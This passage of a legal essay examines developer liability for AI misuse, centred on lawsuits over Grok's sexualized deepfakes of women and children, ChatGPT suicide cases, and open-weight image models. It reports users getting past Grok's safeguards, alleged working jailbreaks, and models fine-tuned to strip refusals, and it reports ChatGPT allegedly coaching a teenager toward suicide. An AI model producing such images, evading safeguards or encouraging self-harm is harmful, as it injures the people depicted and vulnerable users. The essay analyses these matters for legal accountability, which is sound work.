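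The teenagers make the more ambitious argument that an image model trained on pictures of children and able to draw sexual pictures of adults will inevitably combine the two, so a developer can prevent sexual pictures of children only by banning all sexual pictures. They allege that Musk and other decision-makers knew this. If the teenagers can prove it, those decision-makers accepted a practically certain harm when they launched spicy mode. The *Model Penal Code* would count that as knowledge, though not as purpose.

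But Doe describes the technology quite differently. She lists several safeguards, including filters on prompts and on finished images, and says of each that "the deepfakes would never have been created" if xAI had used it properly. Both complaints are probably overstated, because good filters stop most harmful requests but miss some.

The most serious allegation about training comes from a newer proposed class action. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports the claim that xAI uses abusive pictures made by Grok to train it further. This would be very strong evidence of designing for misuse if a person chose those pictures as good examples, but evidence of appalling carelessness if an automatic process collected everything Grok had produced.

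### Safeguards that rivals used

The plaintiffs list measures that they call standard in the industry. Developers can reject prompts that ask for sexual pictures of real people and run a *classifier*, a program that inspects each image before the user sees it. They can also do *red-teaming*, which means hiring outsiders to try to defeat the safeguards before launch. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that Oregon accuses xAI of lacking adequate versions of all three and of failing to monitor how users got past its restrictions.

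The company replied that it has "sophisticated classifiers that screen every prompt" and also check every output. It made this statement in November 2026, without saying whether those classifiers were running the previous December. It also blamed people who were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", but that description fits poorly with the simplest requests, such as asking Grok to put a woman in a bikini, which took little effort to write.

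xAI's January 14 measures are good evidence that it could have done more at the outset, since it introduced them about two weeks after the surge began. But under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, claimants can't use a later safety improvement to prove fault or a defective design. A court may admit the improvement to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that.

A missing safeguard proves little about intent on its own, as the Supreme Court said of Grokster's missing filters and of the gunmakers' failure to improve their designs. A safeguard may be missing because the company launched before it was ready, as xAI seems to have done with Grok Imagine. In July 2025, less than two weeks before the launch, an xAI employee wrote that the company "urgently" needed engineers and researchers for its safety team. When someone expressed surprise that xAI did safety at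 all, the employee answered, "working on it".

Virginia makes a more serious allegation, that xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to promote Grok (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Removing a filter requires a decision, while failing to build one may be an oversight. If "stripped out" means that xAI removed working safeguards to win users, the case for inducement becomes much stronger.

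### What a comparison of refusal rates would show

Doe supports her claims about rivals with the companies' documents and with news reports. A more direct method is to send the same harmful requests to several companies' products and record how often each refuses. The counts of Grok's pictures can't replace such a test, because they leave out the requests that Grok refused. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* can't replace it either, because it assesses only one product. It found that Grok's safety measures failed even in the mode meant for children.

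Suppose that testers, using photographs of adult volunteers who have agreed to this, send 200 undressing requests to each of three image editors in the same week. They also send each editor 200 innocent requests, such as changing the color of a swimsuit in a clothing catalog. Suppose also that company B's editor refuses 30 percent of the undressing requests, its two rivals refuse 97 and 99 percent, and all three refuse about 2 percent of the innocent ones. Company B could then hardly argue that stronger safeguards were impossible or would have ruined its editor for honest customers.

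The innocent requests matter as much as the harmful ones, because if the rivals had also refused a third of the catalog edits, B could reasonably say that it had struck a different balance. The testers would also need to use the same products as ordinary customers, since a company's app may have filters that are missing when businesses connect to the model directly. They would need to repeat each request, because the same prompt can succeed one day and fail the next.

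Even the clearest result would not show B's motive. B might have wanted the business, or it might have a small safety team, a faulty classifier or managers who wrongly believed that the filter worked. Any of these could produce the same 30 percent. The result becomes evidence about B's state of mind only when B's managers see it. If they read the report and don't change the settings, they are facilitating the misuse. If they then advertise that B refuses less than its rivals, they are close to inducing it.

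### Pricing

When X limited the Grok account's image tools to subscribers in January, Grok began answering some undressing requests with the message "You can subscribe to unlock these features" and a link to a payment page. Virginia argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable". X Premium cost $8 a month, and a SuperGrok subscription to the Grok app cost $30. Doe alleges that xAI had advertised spicy mode as a SuperGrok benefit.

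The paywall has a better explanation than the critics allow, because subscribers have given the company payment details and are easier to trace. Conger and colleagues also found that the limit greatly reduced the number of images. But it was an odd response to abuse, because it let paying users keep undressing strangers in images. The attorneys general asked xAI to prevent the pictures, not just charge for them, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

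Doe describes the two weeks before the limit as a "free trial" meant to attract subscribers. That would be strong evidence if xAI had planned the paywall in advance, but the date suggests a hurried reaction to public anger. X's head of product posted on January 6 that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, without mentioning the pictures. The company clearly noticed the traffic, but we would need its internal messages to know whether it also noticed what the traffic consisted of and was pleased.

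### Conduct after warnings

Critics had complained about Grok long before December. In August 2025, a consumer coalition requested an investigation of "Spicy" Grok; a January letter from Winters (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, links to the request. The topless videos of Taylor Swift were also in the news that August. These warnings mainly concerned Grok Imagine, but they gave xAI notice that its technology would undress real people.

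By January 1 a staff member knew about the pictures of children on X. The first limit came a week later and the broader one about two weeks later. Each day of delay meant roughly 270,000 more sexualized images, at the average rate of about 190 a minute that Oregon takes from the Center's estimate. The company says it "acted promptly", and a week is quick for an ordinary software fault, but xAI could have switched off photo editing entirely while it worked on a filter. The paywall shows that it could switch the tool off for most users.

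X was also slow to remove the pictures. Doe says that she reported her picture several times a day and that X took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. Oregon says that nearly 30 percent of the sexualized pictures of children in the Center's study were still public a week or more after the researchers had found them.

Oregon also cites reports of suspected child exploitation to a national clearinghouse, which rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January for xAI and X combined. This increase is weaker evidence than it looks because the figures include X, a social network with its own long-standing problems, and because a company that searches harder will report more. Companies should also be submitting these reports. It is more telling that fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI submitted from 2025 onward initially contained enough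 information for investigators to act on.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) records a formal demand to xAI on January 16, and the 35 attorneys general wrote a week later. They conceded that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualized images. Oregon and Virginia signed that letter ten months before they sued. If they can show that Grok kept undressing people through the app in the meantime, and that xAI left published jailbreaks working, as Virginia alleges, xAI can't plausibly say it didn't know.

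### What the internal records could settle

| Kind of evidence | The most it supports by itself | Records that would test the innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Inducing sexual content, though not clearly of real people | Marketing plans that describe the users xAI hoped to attract |
| Features | Designing for misuse, if the designers had real people's photographs in mind | Design documents, and the pictures that staff used for testing |
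| System prompt | Facilitating, if the authors knew which requests it would let through | Earlier versions, with the reasons for each change |
| Training data | Designing for misuse, if a person selected abusive pictures | Filter settings and the instructions given to people who rated images |
| Missing safeguards | Permitting, or facilitating once managers knew | Test results from before the launch, and the names of those who approved it |
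| Pricing | Very little | Forecasts of income from sexual content, and messages about the January limit |
| Conduct after warnings | Facilitating | Logs of who knew what and when, and of the fixes that managers turned down |

The claimants' lawyers can demand such records once a judge lets a case go forward, so procedural wins like the refusal to pause the women's suit matter more than they seem to.

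Without the records, a claimant can argue, as in *Grokster*, that the evidence is stronger together than in pieces. If xAI has to excuse its slogans as humor, its prompt as a way to reduce needless refusals and its paywall as a security measure, a jury may start to doubt the excuses, because a single motive, attracting people who wanted to see women undressed, would explain all three.

However, another single motive explains nearly as much. xAI may have wanted customers for lawful adult content, hurried to get them with too few safety staff, and never thought properly about consent. That would account for the slogans, the permissive prompt, the missing filters and the line it drew at nudity. A company that behaves like this is probably reckless, but this explanation doesn't involve wanting anyone to be humiliated.

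Haste is a less convincing explanation for what happened after January 1. By then xAI had seen the pictures and had at least one crude way to stop them. If the allegations are true, it was in company B's position for the next week. The published evidence doesn't yet show that xAI was like company D. The evidence for that is strongest for spicy mode and weakest for pictures of children, which xAI's own instructions prohibited.

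Not every claimant needs to prove that xAI wanted the misuse. Doe's complaint begins with defective design and negligence, which don't depend on whether xAI wanted her picture made. Oregon and Virginia are suing under consumer-protection laws and accuse the company of misleading people about its safeguards, so they rely heavily on promises such as X's "zero tolerance" for child exploitation. But Virginia wants $2,500 for each "willful violation", so the company's state of mind could affect how much it owes.

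The teenagers have a harder case to prove. Their first claim is under a federal statute against knowingly producing child pornography with the intent to distribute it. Intent to distribute may be easier to show, since Grok is built to deliver pictures to whoever asks for them. But the teenagers must also show that xAI knew what it was producing, and they allege that the man who made the pictures used another company's app. If no one at xAI saw his requests, the teenagers will have to persuade the court that knowing such pictures were bound to appear counts as knowing about these particular ones.

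## Can a developer be liable without intending or knowing of the harm?

Claims for negligence and defective design, like Doe's against xAI, concern how carefully a company acted and how safe its product was. They are the main legal risk for company A, which tries to block nudification requests but doesn't know which ones get through.

### What negligence requires

A claimant in *negligence* must prove four things: that the defendant had a duty to take care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

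A developer can't defend itself just by showing that none of its staff knew about a particular picture, because it may have been careless not to find out. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Comparing the refusal rates of rival image editors would therefore be more useful as evidence of negligence than of intent.

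The victim of a fake nude may have more trouble with the last requirement. Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and damage to property, and Ramakrishnan points out that it requires care against emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. The colleague in the photograph could therefore lose even if A was obviously careless. Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap by giving developers a duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

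### Is it careless to leave out a filter?

Courts often judge a missing precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand turned this comparison into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor while its attendant was ashore. On Hand's formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

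Suppose a thousand fake nudes a year get past A's current filter, and each does $10,000 of harm on average. A better filter would stop 800 of them, preventing $8 million of expected harm. It would cost $1 million a year to run and would block lawful pictures worth $2 million to A and its customers. That total cost of $3 million is less than the harm prevented, so A is careless if it doesn't use the better filter.

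Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but the better filter misclassifies medical illustrations and swimwear catalogs as fake nudes, and so blocks lawful pictures worth $9 million.

| Invented figures, per year | Precise filter | Crude filter |
|---|---|---|
| Running the filter | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lawful pictures lost | $2 million | $9 million |
| Total cost | $3 million | $10 million |
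| Harm prevented | $8 million | $8 million |
| Is leaving it out careless? | Yes | No |

The result depends on a figure that A knows better than anyone else and would like to exaggerate. The figure for harm is also uncertain, because nobody can say how much money a humiliation is worth. If a jury chose $100,000 per picture, it would find A careless in both columns. But jurors may never see this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they just decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

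A might be careless and still avoid liability if a victim can't prove that the carelessness caused her harm. The precise filter would have stopped 80 percent of the pictures, so any one victim can argue that it would probably have stopped hers. If it would have stopped only 40 percent, A should still have installed it, because it would have prevented $4 million of harm for $3 million. But each victim could then show only a 40 percent chance that the filter would have stopped her picture, and civil courts normally require more than 50 percent. Her lawyers might solve this by obtaining the original request and running it through the precise filter.

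### When someone else does the harm

A needs a filter because people ask for fake nudes, so it can't excuse the lack of one by saying that a user chose to make the picture. American courts often consult the *Restatements*, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. Under the second *Restatement* of torts, someone else's crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. The English decorator who left the front door unlocked was liable for the same reason.

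However, courts often decide that a company had no duty when it was selling an ordinary product in an ordinary way. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly. At the other extreme, Florida's highest court ruled in 2008 that whoever possesses anthrax must guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it.

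An image editor is more like the car than the anthrax, since most customers use it innocently and its misuse doesn't kill hundreds of people. But a car dealer has no part in what the customer does on the road, while A's system receives every request before any harm is done. A duty to screen requests is therefore much less burdensome than a duty to investigate customers.

A pending suit directly raises the question of whether a developer owes a duty to a stranger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had ChatGPT write false clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her friends, family and clients (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)). The alleged harm came from output he requested, and it fell on someone who never used the product. She also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged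 his delusions, which OpenAI can't as easily attribute to his requests.

A 2025 California statute also bars defendants, including developers, from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

### Defective designs and missing warnings

In a product liability case, the claimant tries to show that the product was defective. A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the plan, such as a badly assembled brake. A *design defect* is a flaw in the plan itself, so every copy has it. A company can also be liable for *failure to warn* of a danger it knew or should have known about.

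Courts use two main tests for a design defect. The *risk-utility* test is very close to Hand's formula, because it compares the design's dangers with its benefits. Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. Ramakrishnan thinks this second test is arguably the only one for designs that is "strict", meaning that carelessness is irrelevant, although lawyers often use that word for product liability in general.

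Ashley St. Clair is suing xAI on this basis. She alleges that Grok altered real photographs of her, including some from her childhood, to show her naked (Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists her claims, which include defective design, manufacturing defect, marketing defect and negligence. The design claim fits best, because if Grok made such images when nothing in its design stopped it, then it worked as designed and the manufacturing claim makes little sense.

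The choice of test could matter a lot to St. Clair. Someone who asked Grok to undress her got exactly what they expected, so xAI could argue that it met consumers' expectations. The risk-utility test suits her much better, because it lets a court consider the harm to people in the photographs. Ramakrishnan argues more generally that product liability's focus on consumers can distort cases in which other people are hurt.

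By the spring, St. Clair and xAI were still fighting over where she could sue, which is a separate question from whether Grok was defective. On April 30 she asked a federal judge in Texas to dismiss xAI's suit against her, which she called "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026)).

### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

St. Clair must also show that Grok is a product, because product liability doesn't normally cover services or ideas. The first major ruling on whether a modern chatbot is a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. He had not asked for help in harming anyone else, but the ruling addresses two points that matter to any claim against a developer.

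In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, denied most of the defendants' motions to dismiss. She held that Character.AI was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech.

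Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* presents the ruling as a major defeat for the industry. The group issued the statement jointly with an organization whose founder is one of Garcia's lawyers. Its claim is somewhat too strong. Conway held only that the company hadn't yet persuaded her that chatbot output is protected. Her distinction between the app and the expression in it is also hard to apply to a fake nude, because the missing filter is part of the app but the harm comes from what the picture expresses.

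No higher court will review the ruling, since Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones. Other courts disagree about whether software in general is a product. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. In 2023 a California judge held that social media platforms are not products but let the negligence claims against them continue. A claimant who pleads both product liability and negligence may therefore still be able to proceed on one if a judge rejects the other.

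### The defense that the user misused the product

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT coached him toward suicide. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the harm resulted from the teenager's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to the filing quoted in LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit over U.S. teen’s death*. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's or guardian's consent, and forbid anyone to bypass its protective measures or use it for suicide or self-harm.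 OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT directed him to support resources more than 100 times and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions, The Decoder reported. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable steps to make it safe.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reported.

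The terms of use are a weak basis for calling his use unforeseeable, because a company that forbids something has clearly foreseen it. The hundred referrals support both sides. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard that worked to some extent, but also that the system repeatedly detected danger and continued the conversation. OpenAI's better argument is that he disguised his intentions. If his messages really looked like research for a story, a careful developer might have let the model answer them.

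The defense would apply differently to the colleague in the photograph. Raine was both the user and the victim, and in many states a victim's own fault reduces the damages. The colleague never used the editor and did not agree to anything, so A could blame only the user, whose request was what A should have guarded against.

OpenAI's responsibility was still unresolved on December 1, 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described other families bringing such claims to a San Francisco courtroom. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits against the company.

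### Eight states sue OpenAI

State governments have mostly chosen a different legal theory, based on consumer-protection laws. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under such laws in their own state's courts, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages.

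The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust while misleading the public about its safety. Most of the allegations concern harm to users, but *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states also allege ChatGPT helped people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some also want limits on self-improving models that OpenAI cannot show to be aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). OpenAI says it has built protections for younger users and is still improving them.

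Consumer law lets a state sue over a misleading promise of safety without tracing one injury to one conversation, a difficulty that individual victims face. This approach has worked before, when Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement of child-safety claims by nearly every state. But the theory is harder to apply to harm that a user requested, because the person whom the user attacks usually hasn't relied on anything OpenAI promised. Florida's suit from June adds product liability and failure to warn to its consumer-protection claims, according to State AG Report.

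### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Some scholars think negligence is too lenient a standard. Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil illustrates this with a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off your hand and a company whose blasting hits you with rubble. American law applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil wants to extend it to frontier AI.

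Ramakrishnan argues against a general rule of strict liability, and misuse by users is central to his case. He imagines a model so good at teaching programming that a novice learns enough from it to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. Under such a rule, the developer would have to pay for the theft simply because the model taught the user well.

His main objection, which also applied to B's ten-cent pictures, is that a developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit will refuse too much. For example, Company A's crude filter would block $9 million in lawful pictures. Suppose that $1 million of this is fees to A and the other $8 million is value to its customers. Under strict liability, installing the filter would cost A $2 million, half in lost fees and half to run it, and save it $8 million in damages. A would install it, although people overall would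 lose $10 million to prevent $8 million of harm. Under negligence, A could leave it out without being liable.

In that case, though, the victims of 800 fake nudes would get nothing from A so that its customers could keep their lawful pictures. Ramakrishnan focuses on incentives and social benefits and mostly sets aside fairness between the two sides of a lawsuit. Someone who thinks a company should compensate the people its business hurts won't find the arithmetic persuasive.

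On incentives, Weil (2024) argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that if AI benefits the public, the government should subsidize it directly and still make developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change what a developer blocks. If the government gave A $8 million a year regardless of what it blocked, A would still save $6 million by installing the crude filter. Only a payment tied to the particular lawful pictures would help, and it would be very hard to administer.

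Weil's other arguments, which Ramakrishnan reports from two unpublished manuscripts, are about harms that negligence law may not cover. A court in a negligence case looks for a precaution that the company should have taken, and there may be none if nobody knows how to make a dangerous model safer. Victims may also be unable to prove that more testing would have prevented their injury. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing something too dangerous can itself be negligent, which Pennsylvania's highest court has accepted for drugs that are too harmful for anyone to take. He adds that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the negligence is clear.

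He also opposes a narrower rule that would impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. A developer worth less than a trillion dollars would go bankrupt whether it caused one trillion dollars of damage or five, so strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the risk of the smaller loss. Under a negligence rule, it might avoid liability altogether by being careful.

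For harm that users request, Ramakrishnan's argument against a general rule of strict liability is the stronger one, because almost any useful ability can help a criminal. Weil's point about unpredictable behavior is also less relevant here, since developers know that people will ask for fake nudes and malware. But the objection about lost benefits is weak if strict liability applies only to nudification and the filter is precise.

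Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove, too. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by urging a user to commit suicide, he would let a jury infer from that alone that the developer was careless. This would cover some output that users ask for, because one of his definitions of a malfunction includes behavior that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. It isn't obvious that it covers other requests, because an image editor that draws what the user asked for is working normally.

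### Does testing for harm make a developer more exposed?

Suppose one of A's testers reports a wording that gets past the filter. If A fixes the problem, the report is good evidence of care. If A doesn't, a victim can use the report to show that managers knew of the risk, which may justify *punitive damages*, an extra sum meant to punish. If A had never tested, the victim would have had to prove the danger without evidence from A's own files.

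Ramakrishnan therefore worries that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. The same happens with other products, but regulators often require manufacturers to test those. He finds the problem especially disturbing for frontier AI because the public depends on the developers themselves to discover what their models can do. Strict liability wouldn't solve it, since test results can also help prove causation and lead juries to award higher damages.

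The *Raine* suit shows how a developer can also face liability for not looking for risks. The family alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. If that is true, the lack of testing is itself evidence of carelessness. Testing increases a developer's exposure mainly when the developer finds a problem and does nothing about it. Developers are most tempted to stay ignorant of risks that no competitor tests for, because a claimant then has no industry practice to point to.

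Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could counter this by making developers that injure someone pay extra damages if they had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. He doubts this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks and let outsiders check that they do.

### The new European directive

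The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, so a European court wouldn't need to repeat the argument in *Garcia*. Information, however, does not count as a product. A developer could argue that a dangerous recipe written by its chatbot is only information, while the claimant would call it the result of defective software.

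A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behavior of children. That helps families like the Raines more than the colleague in the photograph, because A could argue that deliberately humiliating someone is never a reasonable use of an editor. The colleague could answer that the public is entitled to expect an editor to refuse such requests.

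Under the directive, if the editor is defective, A is fully liable to the victim even if the user's wrongdoing also contributed to the damage. The victim's own fault can reduce the award. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses.

Even so, the directive may do little for most victims of nudification. It covers death, physical injury, damage to property and data, and psychological harm that doctors recognize as a medical condition. An invasion of privacy is not enough by itself, so a victim who was humiliated but did not become ill would have to sue A under another law.

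## Does responsibility follow a model to other companies and open releases?

Companies A to D run their own models, so they receive every request and can refuse it. But many undressing apps run on a model that someone else trained. Suppose a fifth company, E, sells such an app but has never trained a model. It could pay B for access to B's model, alter an existing model to suit its purpose, or download one whose trained parameters the developer has published. A model with published parameters has *open weights*, and anyone can run or alter it.

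### What the developer can still see and stop

If E pays for access, its app sends each customer's photograph and request to B's servers, where B's model draws the picture. B may not know who the customer is, but it can screen the request, check the picture or close E's account. B loses most of this control if the model runs on someone else's computers.

| How the model reaches the user | What the developer can see | What it can stop | What it can withdraw |
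|---|---|---|---|
| A deployer pays for access | Requests and pictures, unless it has agreed not to look | A single request or the whole app | The deployer's access |
| A deployer alters the model on the developer's servers | The same, plus the examples used to alter it | The alteration itself | The altered model |
| A deployer alters a copy on its own servers | Whatever the contract makes the deployer report | Very little without a court's help | The license |
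| Anyone downloads open weights | Download counts, and whatever people publish | Nothing on users' own computers | The official download, but not existing copies |

A company that runs its own service can act against misuse on a large scale. Riverfront Times' *Grok User Taken to Court for Creating CSAM* lists more than 73,000 reports by xAI to child-protection authorities in a year, and 52,000 suspensions. In 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn*, the digital-forensics expert Hany Farid urges the makers of video generators to adopt safeguards like those on OpenAI's DALL-E, which checks the user's prompt and the finished image. But someone who runs a model at home can remove such checks.

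### The app in the Tennessee suit

The three Tennessee teenagers' suit was originally about another company's paid access to Grok. Their *Class Action Complaint* says police told one girl's mother that the man had made the pictures with xAI's technology, through a phone app. It alleges that the app's maker had bought access to Grok, and that xAI used the app as a "cut-out or middleman" to profit from illegal pictures while avoiding liability.

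The complaint also alleges that xAI's own servers made the pictures. The plaintiffs reason that a company with a secret model keeps it on its own servers even when selling access, because a customer with a copy could pass it on. This is a sensible inference if the app did use Grok. But the complaint doesn't name the app, and it alleges the licensing "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but don't claim to know it firsthand. It names five platforms from xAI's January 28, 2026 announcement of a service for businesses, but police had arrested the man the month before, so the announcement is weak evidence about what he used.

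In July 2026 the plaintiffs amended the complaint to add Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They now say that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since an app can offer several models. However, Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, connects Stability with outside "nudify" apps and xAI with pictures made through Grok in its announcement. The Tennessee pictures may therefore involve open weights, in which case xAI might have had nothing to do with them.

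The amended complaint makes a simpler allegation against xAI. A Wyoming woman says her stepfather used Grok itself to make about 7,000 sexual images from one photograph of her as a child. xAI allegedly sent the authorities a single tip, without the generated images or his IP address. If that is true, xAI had far more opportunity to stop him than Stability has to stop anyone using a downloaded model.

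### When one company supplies the model and another the purpose

Suppose E does pay B for access. E is designing for misuse, but that doesn't automatically make B a designer. If B could have discovered what the app was for and didn't check, B is permitting the misuse. If B knows and keeps serving E, B is facilitating it.

B may notice this more easily with E than with its own customers. If one request in a thousand on B's own site is for a fake nude, B can miss the misuse among the ordinary requests, but E's customers ask for little else. B could also become a designer if it switches off a nudity filter for E knowing what E sells, because it would then have tailored its model to the misuse. B's knowledge matters here because many businesses, such as publishers of medical illustrations, have a good reason to want the filter off.

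The fee matters less than the teenagers suggest in their complaint. If every business pays B the same price per picture, B's income from E is weak evidence of what B wants. Profit matters more to their claim under a federal sex-trafficking statute, which covers anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they knew or should have known was engaged in trafficking. The teenagers would still have to persuade a court that selling access to a model counts as taking part.

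E might instead alter the model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Lee and colleagues note that someone who didn't train the original model can do this. If E fine-tunes a model on nude photographs, E becomes a developer itself, because it decides what the altered model will do.

The original developer's responsibility depends on what the alteration added. E supplied the harmful ability if the original model couldn't draw a convincing nude, but only removed a barrier if the model could already draw one and had learned to refuse. Where E alters the model also matters, because B would almost certainly notice if E uploaded thousands of nude photographs to B's servers for training.

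The European Union's new product liability directive treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others. That gives victims a second company to sue, though a small app maker may have no money to pay them.

### What people have done with open image models

Stable Diffusion, which Stability released in 2022, is the best-documented example of an image model with open weights. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched for altered models on two hosting sites, Hugging Face and Civitai. On Civitai they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most were small add-ons that adapt a model to draw one particular person. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.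 The tagged models also depicted people who were not famous, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

These figures don't show how many sexual pictures people made, since an add-on that depicts an actor can also produce ordinary portraits. About 15 percent of the models had the tag "sexy" and fewer than 1 percent had "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work), but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The researchers also labeled a separate sample by hand and found 2,083 models of real people, 96 percent of which depicted women. This suggests that ordinary portraits were not the main purpose.

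There is less evidence about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce realistic pictures of minors, but they looked only at public models. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that offenders prefer open models for making abuse images because they can work offline, where there is little chance of moderation. Casper also counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned to lack safeguards. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the harm from fake sexual images mainly to a few open models that developers had trained on web data containing pornography and had not safeguarded well. It describes the same pattern emerging in video.

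### What Stability and the hosting sites did

The first Stable Diffusion had a classifier meant to block sexual images. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, a 2023 Stanford study found that the dataset behind the model included images of child sexual abuse. The plaintiffs allege that Stability knew this when it released the model. The study came out a year after the release, so the plaintiffs will need earlier evidence to prove it.

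Stability said that it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2. Some users were angry, and one called the change "censorship". The plaintiffs allege that Stability then weakened the restrictions to win users back. Research cited by Michigan Public gives this some support, as it found that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it, and that people used a later version to make a higher proportion of sexual content. Stability says that it has "robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong".

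If Stability did loosen the filter, it must have known how to make a more restrictive model, so it can't easily say that nothing could be done. But its motive is still in dispute. A filter that removes all nudity may also make a model worse at drawing ordinary bodies, and users may have disliked version 2 for that reason. And if the Tennessee app ran on version 1, loosening the filter later made no difference to the teenagers.

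Hosting sites still have some of the control that Stability gave up, since they can remove altered models from public view. Hugging Face's rules prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people in it, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people there in December 2024. The same sample included 1,884 on Civitai. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, but the rule applied to the pictures displayed on the site, so uploaders could comply by advertising a model with non-sexual pictures.

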